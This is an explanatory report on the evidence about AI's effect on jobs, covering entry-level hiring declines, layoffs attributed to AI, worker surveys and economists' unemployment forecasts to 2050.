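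Within the state, however, claims by college-educated workers in exposed occupations rose after ChatGPT's release and stayed high, while claims by workers in less exposed occupations followed their earlier trend. Claims from exposed occupations also rose sharply in the San Francisco Bay Area and were especially high in the information and professional services sectors.

Technology companies also hired most heavily in those places during the pandemic and then cut back, so the pattern is consistent with an effect of AI but doesn't prove one. The latest figures have improved a little. When Hyman and colleagues measure exposure by what AI could do, new claims from exposed occupations averaged 49,900 a month in the three months to September 2026, 4.4% fewer than the previous three-month average. When they measure it by what people use AI for, claims averaged 65,300 a month, down 9.1%.

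Unemployment benefit claims also leave out many of the people AI is most likely to affect. New graduates usually can't claim because they haven't earned enough, and most freelancers aren't covered. If employers are mainly hiring less rather than laying people off, a count of claims will miss most of the harm.

Overall employment figures can hide losses in small groups, most clearly among young workers. People aged 22 to 25 make up only about 7.6% of the US workforce, so even a steep fall in their employment would barely change the total. The Dallas Fed found in January 2026 that employment had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than in others only among younger workers, and concluded that the effect on national unemployment had been slight.

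## Has AI reduced entry-level hiring?

Employers are hiring fewer young people into the occupations most exposed to AI. Researchers have found this drop in payroll records, government data and online CVs in Britain and the United States, but they disagree about the cause. Hiring in these occupations began falling in 2022, before AI tools could do much junior work, so AI probably didn't start the decline. AI is a more plausible cause from 2024 on, although remote work and a weaker market for graduates could also produce much of this pattern.

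### The Canaries study

The best-known evidence is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the Stanford study of ADP payroll records described in the previous section. In its August 2026 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also broke down employment by age within each fifth of occupations, from November 2022 to June 2026.

Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). This 19% is the study's headline figure.

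For every 1,000 young workers at the start, 570 were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and 430 were in the others. By June 2026, the exposed occupations had fallen to about 507, while the others had grown by 10% to about 473. If the exposed occupations had also grown by 10%, they would have had 627 young workers, about 120 more than they did. Total employment of the age group fell by only 2%, because growth in the less exposed occupations made up for about two-thirds of the loss in the exposed ones.

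Employment grew in every older age group, by up to 11% for people aged 35 to 40, and varied much less with AI exposure. The gap among young workers opened because employers hired fewer of them into exposed jobs, not because they dismissed them at a higher rate. Separation rates fell everywhere, and at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed.

The losses also depend on how people use AI. Anthropic sorts conversations with its Claude models by whether the person hands a task over to the model or gets help doing it. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where more of the conversations handed over the task. An occupation one standard deviation higher on that measure had about 10% lower employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds, and the link weakened steadily with age. Occupations where more of the conversations were for help had slightly faster employment growth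 for workers over 40. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these results their most direct evidence on how AI might be causing the gap. The evidence is suggestive, but people may hand over work most often in jobs made up of simple, routine tasks, and employers could have been cutting those jobs anyway.

### Why the headline figure changed

The first version of the study, in August 2025, reported a 13% decline, and the November 2025 version reported 16%. The 19% does not continue that series because it was calculated differently. The earlier figures compared workers at the same firm in the same month, which removes the effect of anything that affects the whole firm. The 19% is a simple comparison of two growth rates. By that measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and has grown by four points in 11 months.

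The new figure is easier to understand but weaker as evidence about AI. If a software company freezes all hiring because investors have stopped funding it, the old method ignores the freeze and the new one counts it towards the gap. The old method had also become less dependable. When the researchers improved how they match job titles to occupations and filled in missing titles, the simple comparison hardly changed, but the firm-adjusted estimates moved more. Summarising the revision in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) accept that this raises "legitimate questions" about how much of the gap AI caused.

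The size of the gap may also be particular to ADP's clients. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth fell 13 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth at the ADP firms. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the gap was only 2 points and could have been zero. In professional services, information and finance, the gap was 23 points in one source and 21 in the other. The sources differ mainly on education, health and public administration. There is therefore good evidence of a large gap in typical office industries, but not in the economy as a whole.

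### Interest rates

*Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026), a paper by two Google economists, makes the most detailed case that something other than AI caused the fall in entry-level hiring. Its analysis of 238 million US job adverts found that vacancies in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, when the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates and more than six months before ChatGPT was released. Almost half of the fall in employment of young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, before OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT for companies. Google has an interest in this conclusion, but the timing is hard to dismiss.

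Iscenko and Curto Millet also argue that a general hiring slowdown would look like a decline specific to young workers. If an occupation had the same number of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and employers hired and dismissed nobody for a year, the 22–25 group would shrink by a quarter, because the 22-year-olds would turn 23 and no one would replace them. Every older group would stay the same size, because younger colleagues would age into it. By the same arithmetic, if everyone joined at 22, a 12% cut in hiring from November 2022 to June 2026 would shrink the youngest group by 11%.

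This is a good reason not to treat the lack of losses among older staff as proof that AI is replacing juniors, but it doesn't explain why hiring fell more in exposed occupations than in others. Iscenko and Curto Millet attribute that difference to interest rates. About 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth are in information, finance or professional services, compared with under 2% in the least exposed fifth, and they argue that these industries are especially sensitive to borrowing costs. They also found that adverts for junior and senior roles in exposed occupations fell in parallel.

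*Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, a reply by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), uses an existing estimate of how strongly each occupation reacts to interest rates. By that estimate, occupations exposed to AI react less than others, because construction and similar work react most. Adjusting for this reaction narrowed the gap between the most and least exposed fifths only from 17.9 points to 17.8. The test is weak, as the researchers partly acknowledge, because the estimate uses rate changes from before 2020 and mainly captures industries that make goods. It may therefore miss how the 2022 rate rises affected software companies.

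In their reply, the researchers also concede part of the argument about timing. When they compared workers within the same firm, the decline only became clear in 2024, and they accept that other factors probably explain at least some of the earlier fall. As with programmers, AI is a more plausible cause of the later decline. But this timing comes from the firm-adjusted method, whose estimates later proved sensitive to how the researchers prepared the data.

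Lee Tucker's Census Bureau paper, *You're (not) Hired* (2026), offers a better test of the role of interest rates. It estimates how industries responded to unexpected rate changes and finds that AI-exposed industries were not unusually sensitive to them. Monetary policy could explain at most a quarter of young workers' relative job losses up to mid-2025.

### Pandemic hiring and earlier trends

The end of the pandemic hiring boom at technology companies probably does not explain much of the loss of junior jobs on its own. The Canaries gap barely changes without computer occupations and shrinks only slightly without technology firms. High-tech industries also employ only about 10% of young graduates, the same share as among all workers with degrees, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026).

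The pandemic had already shifted employment in the exposed jobs before ChatGPT. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth, because office staff could keep working when restaurants and shops closed. It has since fallen by about 30 points on the same measure. The first 13 points or so reversed the pandemic gain by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. The rest of the fall left relative employment about 17 points below its 2018–19 level.

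The decline has continued for more than three years, including a period when interest rates were falling. If it were only a correction of pandemic hiring, it should have stopped in late 2022. Its persistence is one of the stronger arguments for a lasting change in what employers want, though AI may not be the cause. Tucker also found that some shifts in young people's hiring and employment began around the start of the pandemic.

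### Remote work

The pandemic also moved much office work into people's homes, and the jobs people can do at home are mostly the ones AI can help with. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) found a rank correlation of 0.77 between an occupation's AI exposure and its suitability for remote work, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Remote work could reduce junior hiring because new staff need supervision and learn by watching colleagues, and both are harder at a distance.

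Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million hires and 407 million job adverts in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Taken alone, high AI exposure and high remote-work exposure each predict a fall of around five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they analysed both together, the remote-work effect remained, while the AI effect shrank sharply, often becoming statistically indistinguishable from zero. Employers that advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 also later hired relatively fewer juniors than similar employers that didn't.

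Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work to the payroll records and found that most of the AI gap remained. They got the same result when they repeated Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could. The two teams may disagree because their data differ. Lambert and Schindler use online CVs and judge seniority by position, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues use payroll records and age.

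Remote work doesn't easily explain slower growth in jobs that are hard to do from home. Bank tellers, receptionists and filing clerks are highly exposed to AI, and "Canaries" reports slower growth for young workers in jobs like these. But AI exposure and remote work are so closely correlated that small differences in data can change which one appears to matter. Lambert and Schindler don't rule out large effects of AI, and their findings cover only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025.

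British Progress' *How the WFH factor complicates the AI jobs story* reports that in the same four countries, the junior share of new hires is 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level, with entry-level hires down 14–29% and senior hires up 5–21%. The similar pattern across four economies suggests a common cause but doesn't show which one, because all four adopted ChatGPT and remote work and raised interest rates at about the same time.

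### Education

Education weakens the Canaries result more than any other factor. The table gives the gap in employment growth between the fifths most and least exposed to AI, for workers aged 22 to 25, from November 2022 to June 2026. Canaries runs every test on two panels of firms.

| What the researchers allowed for | Gap at firms followed since 2018 | Gap at firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
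| Nothing | −17.9 points | −19.3 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees cuts the gap by half or more. The −9.1 figure is only weakly significant, and the other three figures in the last two rows could be due to chance.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer two explanations for why their estimates of AI's effect are smaller when they allow for education. Pandemic schooling may have left recent graduates less prepared, or demand for them may have weakened for some other reason, in which case the smaller figures are the better estimate. Alternatively, AI may be best at the written, formal knowledge that degrees teach. Jobs that employ many graduates would then be falling behind because of AI, and allowing for education would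 remove part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure.

The data can't settle this, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, so there are almost no low-exposure graduate jobs for comparison. But in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, employment of young workers still fell in the most exposed jobs and rose in the least exposed. That difference extends up to age 30, and worse-prepared graduates can't easily explain it. In occupations where most workers have degrees, employment of young workers has fallen overall and AI exposure makes less difference.

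### What other studies found

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) compares employers instead of occupations. It counts a firm as an adopter if the firm had advertised for someone to install or run generative AI. By March 2025, about 10,400 of the 281,000 US firms in the data had done so, and they accounted for 16% of jobs. Starting in early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell by about 9% over six quarters relative to other firms, while senior employment kept growing as before.

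Slower hiring caused the fall in junior employment, as in the Canaries study. Fewer juniors left the adopting firms, but hiring fell by much more. Hosseini and Lichtinger also compared junior and senior staff within the same firm, so a company-wide slump can't explain the result. They found no sign that juniors at these firms were unusually sensitive to interest rates. After 2023, tasks that AI can do also disappeared disproportionately from the adopters' junior job adverts.

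The timing is again hard to explain, since few firms could have automated junior work within months of ChatGPT's release. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers were cutting back on roles they expected AI to take over, though the researchers can't test this directly. If those employers overestimated AI, the decline may prove temporary. Remote work remains a possible explanation here too, because firms that went remote were more likely to adopt generative AI later, according to earlier research cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues.

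Tucker uses government records, which avoid the worry that ADP's clients or LinkedIn's users are unrepresentative. The records identify industries and states but not occupations. In the fifth of industry-and-state groups most exposed to AI, hiring of 22- to 24-year-olds dropped as soon as ChatGPT came out, and their employment was 12% lower ten quarters later, after statistical adjustments. Employment in less exposed industries held steady. The hiring rate had mostly recovered by early 2025, but only because it is measured against the number of young employees, which had fallen.

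In Britain, Bouke Klein Teeselink analysed millions of job adverts and LinkedIn profiles from 2021 to 2025. King's College London (2025), where Klein Teeselink teaches, reports that firms with staff highly exposed to AI cut total employment by 4.5% and junior positions by 5.8%. Almost all of the lost jobs were junior. Judging by those figures, "junior" probably covers well over half the staff, so the result applies to a much broader group than new graduates.

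Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory have also found a possible effect. Using survey data, they estimated that the rate at which young people start jobs in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 14% in relative terms, a decline that is barely statistically significant. Some of the young people may have stayed in the jobs they had or chosen other careers, and the survey may have recorded some job changes wrongly. The trade outlet TechInformed reports that the tentative slowdown is among workers aged 22 to 25, and that three days after publication Anthropic corrected a chart in which the labels of the exposed and unexposed groups were swapped.

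Job adverts are a more recent but indirect measure. Irwin and Brown report that the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that, in industries with widespread AI use, the entry-level share of adverts in the year to June 2026 was 3–8% below its 2021–2026 average. In the wider economy, the entry-level share had hardly changed.

### Are graduates out of work?

Unemployment among recent US graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, according to SIEPR. That is high for graduates, but AI is not clearly the cause. The Economic Policy Institute considers slow hiring across the economy a major cause, since first-time job seekers depend most on vacancies. Lambert and Schindler cite an estimate that remote work accounts for 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since 2019.

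*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no spike in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, when one would be expected if AI were shutting them out of work. The paper used the government's household survey to compare June, July and August with the same months in the previous four years, because graduate unemployment is always nearly two percentage points higher in summer. Recent graduates' unemployment also did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees.

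Fairlie and Wu also calculated a broader unemployment rate that included graduates who wanted a job but hadn't been looking. This rate was nearly two points higher but also showed no significant increase. Within 2026, they found some sign of higher unemployment in occupations suited to remote work. The household survey includes few recent graduates each month, so it could miss a modest effect.

A ZipRecruiter survey, reported in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), found that the share of recent graduates who got a job within three months rose from 63% to 77% in a year. But the survey counts any job, which a ZipRecruiter economist said could include fast food or food delivery. Only a quarter of the graduates were on the career path they most wanted.

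These results can fit with the Canaries study. If a 23-year-old who wanted to be an analyst works in a shop instead, the unemployment rate doesn't rise, but there is one fewer young worker in an exposed occupation and one more in a less exposed one, which is the pattern in the payroll records. She is harmed through lower pay and a slower start to her career.

### Why would novices lose out if AI helps them most?

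Experiments on AI at work seem to predict the opposite of a decline in entry-level hiring. In one study that SIEPR describes, support staff at a large call centre resolved 15% more problems an hour on average after they started using an AI assistant. Novices and less-skilled staff resolved about 30% more, while the most skilled staff got no faster and the quality of their answers slipped slightly. Several studies of programming and writing also found the largest gains among less-experienced or weaker workers.

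AI can reduce the number of jobs for novices even when it helps them more than other workers. If each novice handles 30% more calls, an employer needs only 77 novices to do the work of 100, since customers don't call more often when answering them becomes cheaper. The employer still needs all its experienced staff. But novices can now do nearly as well as experienced colleagues for less pay, which is a reason to hire more of them.

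Hosseini and Lichtinger model both effects, along with the possibility that AI does some junior tasks outright. In their model, novice employment rises only if employers give juniors enough of the work that seniors used to do. They found no measurable movement of senior tasks into junior roles in the adopters' job adverts, so the effect that would help novices seems weak.

The type of software also matters. The call-centre assistant helped a person answer customers, so the company still needed that person. An AI agent that answers customers by itself removes the need for a novice. *Canaries* highlights two occupations for their losses of young workers, customer service and software development.

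Experience may have become more valuable because experienced workers can often spot errors in a model's answers that novices miss. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that depend on knowledge people can learn from books, and that experienced workers did better in jobs that depend on practice and judgement. However, the result for book knowledge disappears when they control for education.

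Employers hire juniors partly as an investment, accepting poor work at first because trainees improve. The routine tasks that trainees do help pay for their training. If AI does those tasks, a new graduate costs the employer more in the first two years, and the employer may prefer to hire someone another company has trained. Employers can't all do this, because somebody has to hire beginners for there to be experienced staff.

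### Separating cause from coincidence

The ideal evidence would come from employers that got AI at different times for reasons unrelated to their hiring. The call-centre study used a staggered rollout of this kind, but it measured productivity. A similar study of junior hiring would be much more convincing than comparing occupations. The Canaries researchers can't do one at present because ADP hides its clients' identities, so they can't match payrolls to AI purchases. They compared states instead. Employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs fell by about 19% in the states that use Claude most, and it fell least in the states that use Claude least. But states with many AI users also tend to have many technology companies and remote workers, so this comparison adds little evidence that AI caused the decline.

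If AI has made novices less useful to employers, starting salaries in exposed jobs should eventually fall. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no clear link between AI exposure and young people's starting pay, but this is only weak evidence against AI as the cause, because salaries adjust slowly and the data leave out bonuses and shares. It is equally evidence against interest rates or remote work as the cause, since they would also reduce demand for juniors.

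From November 2022 to July 2025, the Canaries gap grew by almost half a percentage point a month. Over the next 11 months it grew by a little over a third of a point a month, even though AI tools improved enormously. If AI were the only cause, the gap should probably have grown faster in the later period. AI's share of the effect may have grown while the effects of interest rates and pandemic hiring faded, but then AI can't have caused most of the earlier decline.

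The rival explanations also lead to different predictions. If remote work is the problem, junior hiring should recover at companies that bring staff back to the office. If high interest rates are the cause, it should recover as borrowing gets cheaper and overall hiring picks up. Software is an early test, because SIEPR reports that job adverts for developers grew faster than those for other occupations over the past year. If employers fill those jobs with experienced people and young developers' employment keeps falling, a general shortage of vacancies will no longer explain the decline.

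## How many announced layoffs are due to AI?

US employers blamed AI for 142,393 of the job cuts they announced from January to November 2026, equal to about 0.8% of all US layoffs in that time. AI may have caused fewer, because employers can use it as an excuse, or more, because employers don't publicly announce most layoffs. Laid-off workers' accounts suggest a similar share, about 1%. These figures exclude jobs that employers stopped filling.

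### Where the headline numbers come from

Most headlines about AI layoffs rely on Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers pay to help laid-off staff find new work. Each month it counts the job cuts that US-based employers announce and sorts them by the reason the employer gave. Its latest report, summarised in Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026), counts 75,321 cuts in November, the most in any month since May. Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) lists the reasons employers gave.

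| Period | Announced cuts | Cuts blamed on AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 1,206,374 | about 55,000 | 5% |
| March 2026 | 60,620 | 15,341 | 25% |
| May 2026 | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October 2026 | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

The total for 2025 comes from CME Group, the March figures from Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated*, and the AI counts for May and October from Lichtenberg's (2026) Fortune article *Goldman crunches the layoff math*.

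AI was the most common reason employers gave for announced layoffs for much of 2026, but market and economic conditions have since overtaken it. Employers blamed those conditions for 130,531 cuts through October and another 25,107 in November, or about 155,600 for the year, compared with 142,393 for AI.

The monthly count of layoffs attributed to AI is erratic. It rose almost seventeenfold between October and November, far faster than AI's ability to replace workers could have improved. March, May and November account for more than half of the year's total. Announcements by a few big companies can therefore make AI layoffs appear to surge or vanish.

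Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods maker, probably accounts for most of November's jump. It said that month that it planned to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20–30% by 2030, and it named AI among the reasons. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts in November. Employers in Ohio, where the company is based, announced 15,790, up from 1,380 a year earlier. If most of those cuts are part of this plan, the November count includes thousands of jobs that will not disappear for years. Many are probably in factories and warehouses, so they are weak evidence about white-collar work.

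Cuts in insurance are more relevant to the worry about office jobs. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November, the most in any month on record and slightly more than the 5,459 in November 2008. Allstate cited AI as a factor in its cuts. Until then, the companies blaming AI had mostly been technology firms. *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网, lists Block, Snap and Atlassian among them.

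### The count in proportion

US employers laid off or dismissed 1.6 million people in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Summary* (2026). That is 1.0% of all jobs, close to a record low. Employers blamed AI for 55,000 cuts in 2025, about 0.3% of that year's roughly 21 million layoffs. The share has roughly tripled in 2026, to 0.8%, and November's spike in cuts blamed on AI was about 1.3% of a typical month's layoffs.

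All the cuts that Challenger counted in 2026, for any reason, come to only about 4% of US layoffs. Large companies announce job cuts, but smaller employers often don't, such as a dental practice that buys AI phone software and lets its receptionist go. Nobody knows how many of the other 96% of layoffs are due to AI. Applying Challenger's 21% to every layoff would give almost four million AI layoffs in 11 months, which is far too many to be plausible, because small employers use AI less and a great deal of turnover comes from seasonal jobs, failed businesses and dismissals for poor work.

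Total layoffs also fell by 324,000 between October 2025 and October 2026, while the year's count of job cuts that employers attributed to AI rose by 160%. AI may have caused layoffs that were offset by declines elsewhere, but it has not pushed up the national total. The AI count also doesn't closely track layoffs in the industries where AI should matter most. In October, employers attributed only 1,265 cuts to AI, but layoffs in the information sector, which includes software publishers, rose by 25,000.

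### What employers mean when they blame AI

A layoff "due to AI" can describe at least three situations. Software may now do the work, so the employer no longer needs the person. The employer may be cutting staff to pay for AI. Or the employer may have hired too many people during the pandemic and blame AI because that looks better than admitting the mistake. Only the third is AI-washing, which means blaming AI for a layoff that has another cause.

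Suppose a software company has 1,000 engineers who each cost it $200,000 a year, and it decides to spend $20,000 per engineer on AI tools. It can cover the $20 million bill by dismissing 100 of them. Its announcement could be identical in three different cases. If the other 900 then produce as much as the full team did, AI has replaced 100 people. If they produce less, the company has given up some output to buy software it hopes will pay off later. If it had planned to dismiss 100 engineers anyway, AI didn't cause the layoffs.

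Andy Challenger, the outplacement firm's chief revenue officer, said in April that the money for individual jobs was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing the jobs themselves. That is plausible for a single company, but layoffs can't have paid for much of the industry's AI spending. Technology companies have announced 178,450 job cuts this year. At $200,000 a job, those cuts would save about $36 billion a year, while AI-related investment by companies worldwide is more than $1 trillion in 2026.

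Technology is also the sector where over-hiring is the most likely explanation for layoffs. Challenger said in late 2025 that some industries were cutting back after the pandemic hiring boom just as they were adopting AI, according to Bloomberg's *US Companies Announce Most October Job Cuts in Over 20 Years* (2025). When both happen at once, even the managers who choose the cuts may not know which jobs would have survived without AI.

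Sam Altman's claim that some employers use AI as an excuse for layoffs is plausible, because investors tend to prefer a company that is modernising to one with falling sales. Most executives in the Atlanta Fed's survey reported no effect on headcount so far, which adds to the suspicion. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) makes a similar point, citing a workplace analytics company's finding that AI users worked 90 minutes a day longer than other staff. This is weak evidence, because busy people may be more likely to use AI, and people who work longer may also get more done.

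A company that worries about bad publicity can instead hide AI's role by calling its cuts "restructuring", a reason that covers almost anything. Employers gave that reason for 128,255 job cuts in the first 11 months of 2025, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025). If AI was behind a tenth of those, the 2025 count of AI layoffs should have been about 13,000, or nearly a quarter, higher. The available data can't show whether employers hide more AI layoffs than they falsely report.

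### The jobs nobody announces

Even an honest count of layoffs would miss much of AI's effect, because an employer can shrink without laying anyone off. About 2.1% of US workers quit their jobs each month. An employer with that quit rate that replaced nobody would lose 22% of its staff in a year. Quit rates are lower in most office jobs than in restaurants and shops, but Procter & Gamble has until 2030. It could reach even a 30% reduction by then if about 8.5% of its workforce left each year, including retirements, and it didn't replace them. Existing staff might never be laid off, but job seekers would have fewer openings to apply for. The evidence on entry-level hiring suggests that many of those job seekers are young.

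Goldman Sachs has tried to measure both effects. Lichtenberg reports that its economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is close to Challenger's figure of about 193,000 from 2023 to October 2026, since both count what companies say. Goldman also estimated in June that AI was reducing employment in affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month after allowing for gains. This estimate can capture jobs that employers never filled, but it depends on Goldman's model of how employment would have grown without AI.

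Goldman's estimate of 11,000 jobs a month is close to the 12,000 cuts a month that Challenger linked to AI in the first ten months of 2026, but neither figure confirms the other because they measure different things. Goldman's includes avoided hiring and subtracts new jobs, while Challenger's counts only announced cuts, some of which may never happen. A loss of 11,000 jobs a month is about 130,000 a year, or less than 0.1% of US employment.

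Goldman also estimates that since 2022, construction jobs linked to data centres have grown by 319,000 more than the normal trend in construction. That is more than the number of layoffs, but the new jobs do little for a laid-off graphic designer, and they end when the buildings are finished.

A recession would make employers' stated reasons for layoffs even harder to interpret. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Briggs's finding that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. If an employer replaced 500 clerks with software during a slump and truthfully blamed the economy for the timing, Challenger's AI count would not include those layoffs.

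### What laid-off workers say

In February 2026, Gallup asked people who were out of work because of a layoff to describe the main reason for it in their own words. Only 1% named AI or automation, according to James and Pendell's *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*. The survey reached more than 23,000 workers, but only about 660 of them had been laid off, so the 1% represents around seven people. Given sampling error, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 2%.

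Even so, it is very close to the 0.8% from employers' announcements. Challenger mostly covers large companies, while Gallup includes people from employers of every size but leaves out anyone who had already found another job. Both rely largely on employers' explanations, because workers usually know only what their employer told them. Human Resources Director's *Workers who skip AI tools are paying for it with their jobs* reports that 15% in the Gallup survey blamed restructuring and 11% blamed budget or cost-cutting. James and Pendell accept that AI may have influenced some of those decisions.

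Asking about AI directly gives a higher number. In mid-2025, the polling firm Verasight asked Americans who had lost a job in the past year whether AI or automation had played a role. In *Few people pin job losses directly on AI*, 4% said AI had replaced their role, another 9% said it had reduced the need for their role, and 73% said it had nothing to do with losing their job. The survey had only 139 respondents and a margin of error of 10 points. Timing doesn't explain why its figures are higher than Gallup's, because it ran before the AI count surged. The wording may explain it, since someone who would have written "they reorganised my team" can also agree that AI played a part.

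Gallup's results also show little sign that employers are singling out office staff for layoffs. Technical and professional workers made up 37% of laid-off people, the same as their share of the workforce. Technology workers were overrepresented, making up 13% of laid-off people but 6% of employed people.

AI could also affect whom employers lay off. Bloomberg's *Tech Workers Who Rarely Use AI Face Triple the Layoff Risk* (2026) reports that technology workers who used AI less than monthly had an 18% predicted chance of being laid off, compared with 6% for those who used it more often. Employers may be keeping the people who use AI, or declining teams may have been the last to get the tools. Gallup's survey isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

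### Why 27% of young adults know a victim

Axios' *Youth poll* reports that 27% of 1,075 Americans aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer had replaced them with AI. The research firm Generation Lab ran the poll for the news site in the summer of 2026. The 27% doesn't necessarily conflict with Gallup's 1%, because Gallup's figure is a share of people who had been laid off, while Axios' is a share of all young adults, each of whom was also answering for everyone they knew.

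If a fraction p of workers have lost a job to AI, and someone knows n workers, the chance that they know at least one victim is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

By October 2026, employers had attributed about 193,000 job cuts since 2023 to AI, or one for every 850 people now employed. At that rate, someone who knew 270 workers would have a 27% chance of knowing at least one person whose job was cut. That is a lot of people to know, but it is possible if the count includes relatives, former colleagues and old classmates. If the true number of AI layoffs were three times as high, someone who knew only 90 workers would have the same chance.

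Layoffs cluster in particular companies and cities, so some people know several people who were laid off and many know none, which lowers the 27% estimate. People also often don't know why an acquaintance lost a job, and may assume it was AI because they have heard so much about it. Cyrus Beschloss, who runs Generation Lab, said it was easy for young people to blame "one faceless thing". Some respondents may also have counted friends who couldn't get a first job, although the question was about people whom AI had replaced.

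The poll therefore can't show how many jobs AI has taken. It does show that a small number of layoffs can reach many people, and that more than a quarter of young Americans believe they or someone they know has already lost a job to AI.

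## What do economists and forecasters expect?

Most economists don't expect AI to cause mass unemployment, even if the technology improves very quickly. In the most detailed survey of 2026, the typical economist expected US unemployment of 5% in 2030, or 6% if AI could outperform people at most mental and physical work by then. But economists also think rapid progress would push millions of people out of the labour force, and the unemployment rate doesn't count them.

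### The Clark Center poll

In May 2026 the Clark Center at the University of Chicago's business school asked a panel of US economists whether, over the next ten years, the use of AI would "lead to a substantial increase in the unemployment rates in advanced countries". Almost two-thirds were uncertain, a quarter disagreed and fewer than 10% agreed, with answers weighted by confidence, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026).

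An economist who answered "uncertain" could have seen a 15% chance of a large rise or a 50% chance. The question also didn't define "substantial", so two economists who both expected unemployment to rise by two points could have given opposite answers.

The panel was more confident about pay. More than half agreed that AI would reduce the earnings potential of substantial numbers of high-skilled workers, while 13% disagreed and 36% were uncertain. Robert Shimer agreed but expected some high-skilled workers to gain. Daron Acemoglu was uncertain. He said there was little evidence of harm to high-skilled workers outside coding, and expected AI to displace customer service staff.

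### Forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid progress

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked people for numerical forecasts rather than whether they agreed with statements. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 401 members of the American public and 38 "superforecasters", who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. About half of the AI experts worked at AI companies and the rest in policy research. The questionnaire took eight hours on average.

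Participants made an overall forecast, then separate forecasts for three levels of AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses all freelance programmers, paralegals, customer service agents and clerical workers, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. The scenarios describe what AI can do, but employers might be slow to use it.

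On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. The tables show the median forecasts.

| US labour force participation | Economists, 2030 | AI experts, 2030 | Economists, 2050 | AI experts, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall forecast | 61.0% | 61.3% | 58.3% | 59.7% |
| Slow progress | 61.5% | 62.0% | 59.2% | 59.7% |
| Moderate progress | 60.7% | 61.1% | 57.0% | 59.0% |
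| Rapid progress | 59.3% | 60.0% | 55.0% | 54.0% |

| US unemployment rate | Economists, 2030 | AI experts, 2030 | Economists, 2050 | AI experts, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall forecast | 5.0% | 4.8% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Slow progress | 5.0% | 4.6% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Moderate progress | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| Rapid progress | 6.0% | 7.0% | 6.0% | 8.0% |

The AI experts' median forecasts are much closer to the economists' than to Dario Amodei's 10–20%. But a quarter of the AI experts expected unemployment of at least 9.9% in 2030 if progress is rapid, and at least 13.5% in 2050.

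Participants also named a rate they thought unemployment had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. For 2030, the median economist chose 7.8% overall and 9.9% under rapid progress. The typical economist therefore sees about a one-in-ten chance that unemployment will reach 10% even if AI can do nearly everything, and a much smaller chance overall.

The expected loss of jobs is larger than the unemployment figures suggest. Together, the economists' two medians for 2030 imply that about 55.7% of adults would have a job under rapid progress and 58.4% under slow progress. That is a difference of a little over 7 million jobs, given roughly 276 million American adults. This estimate is rough because the median economist on one question may not be the median on the other.

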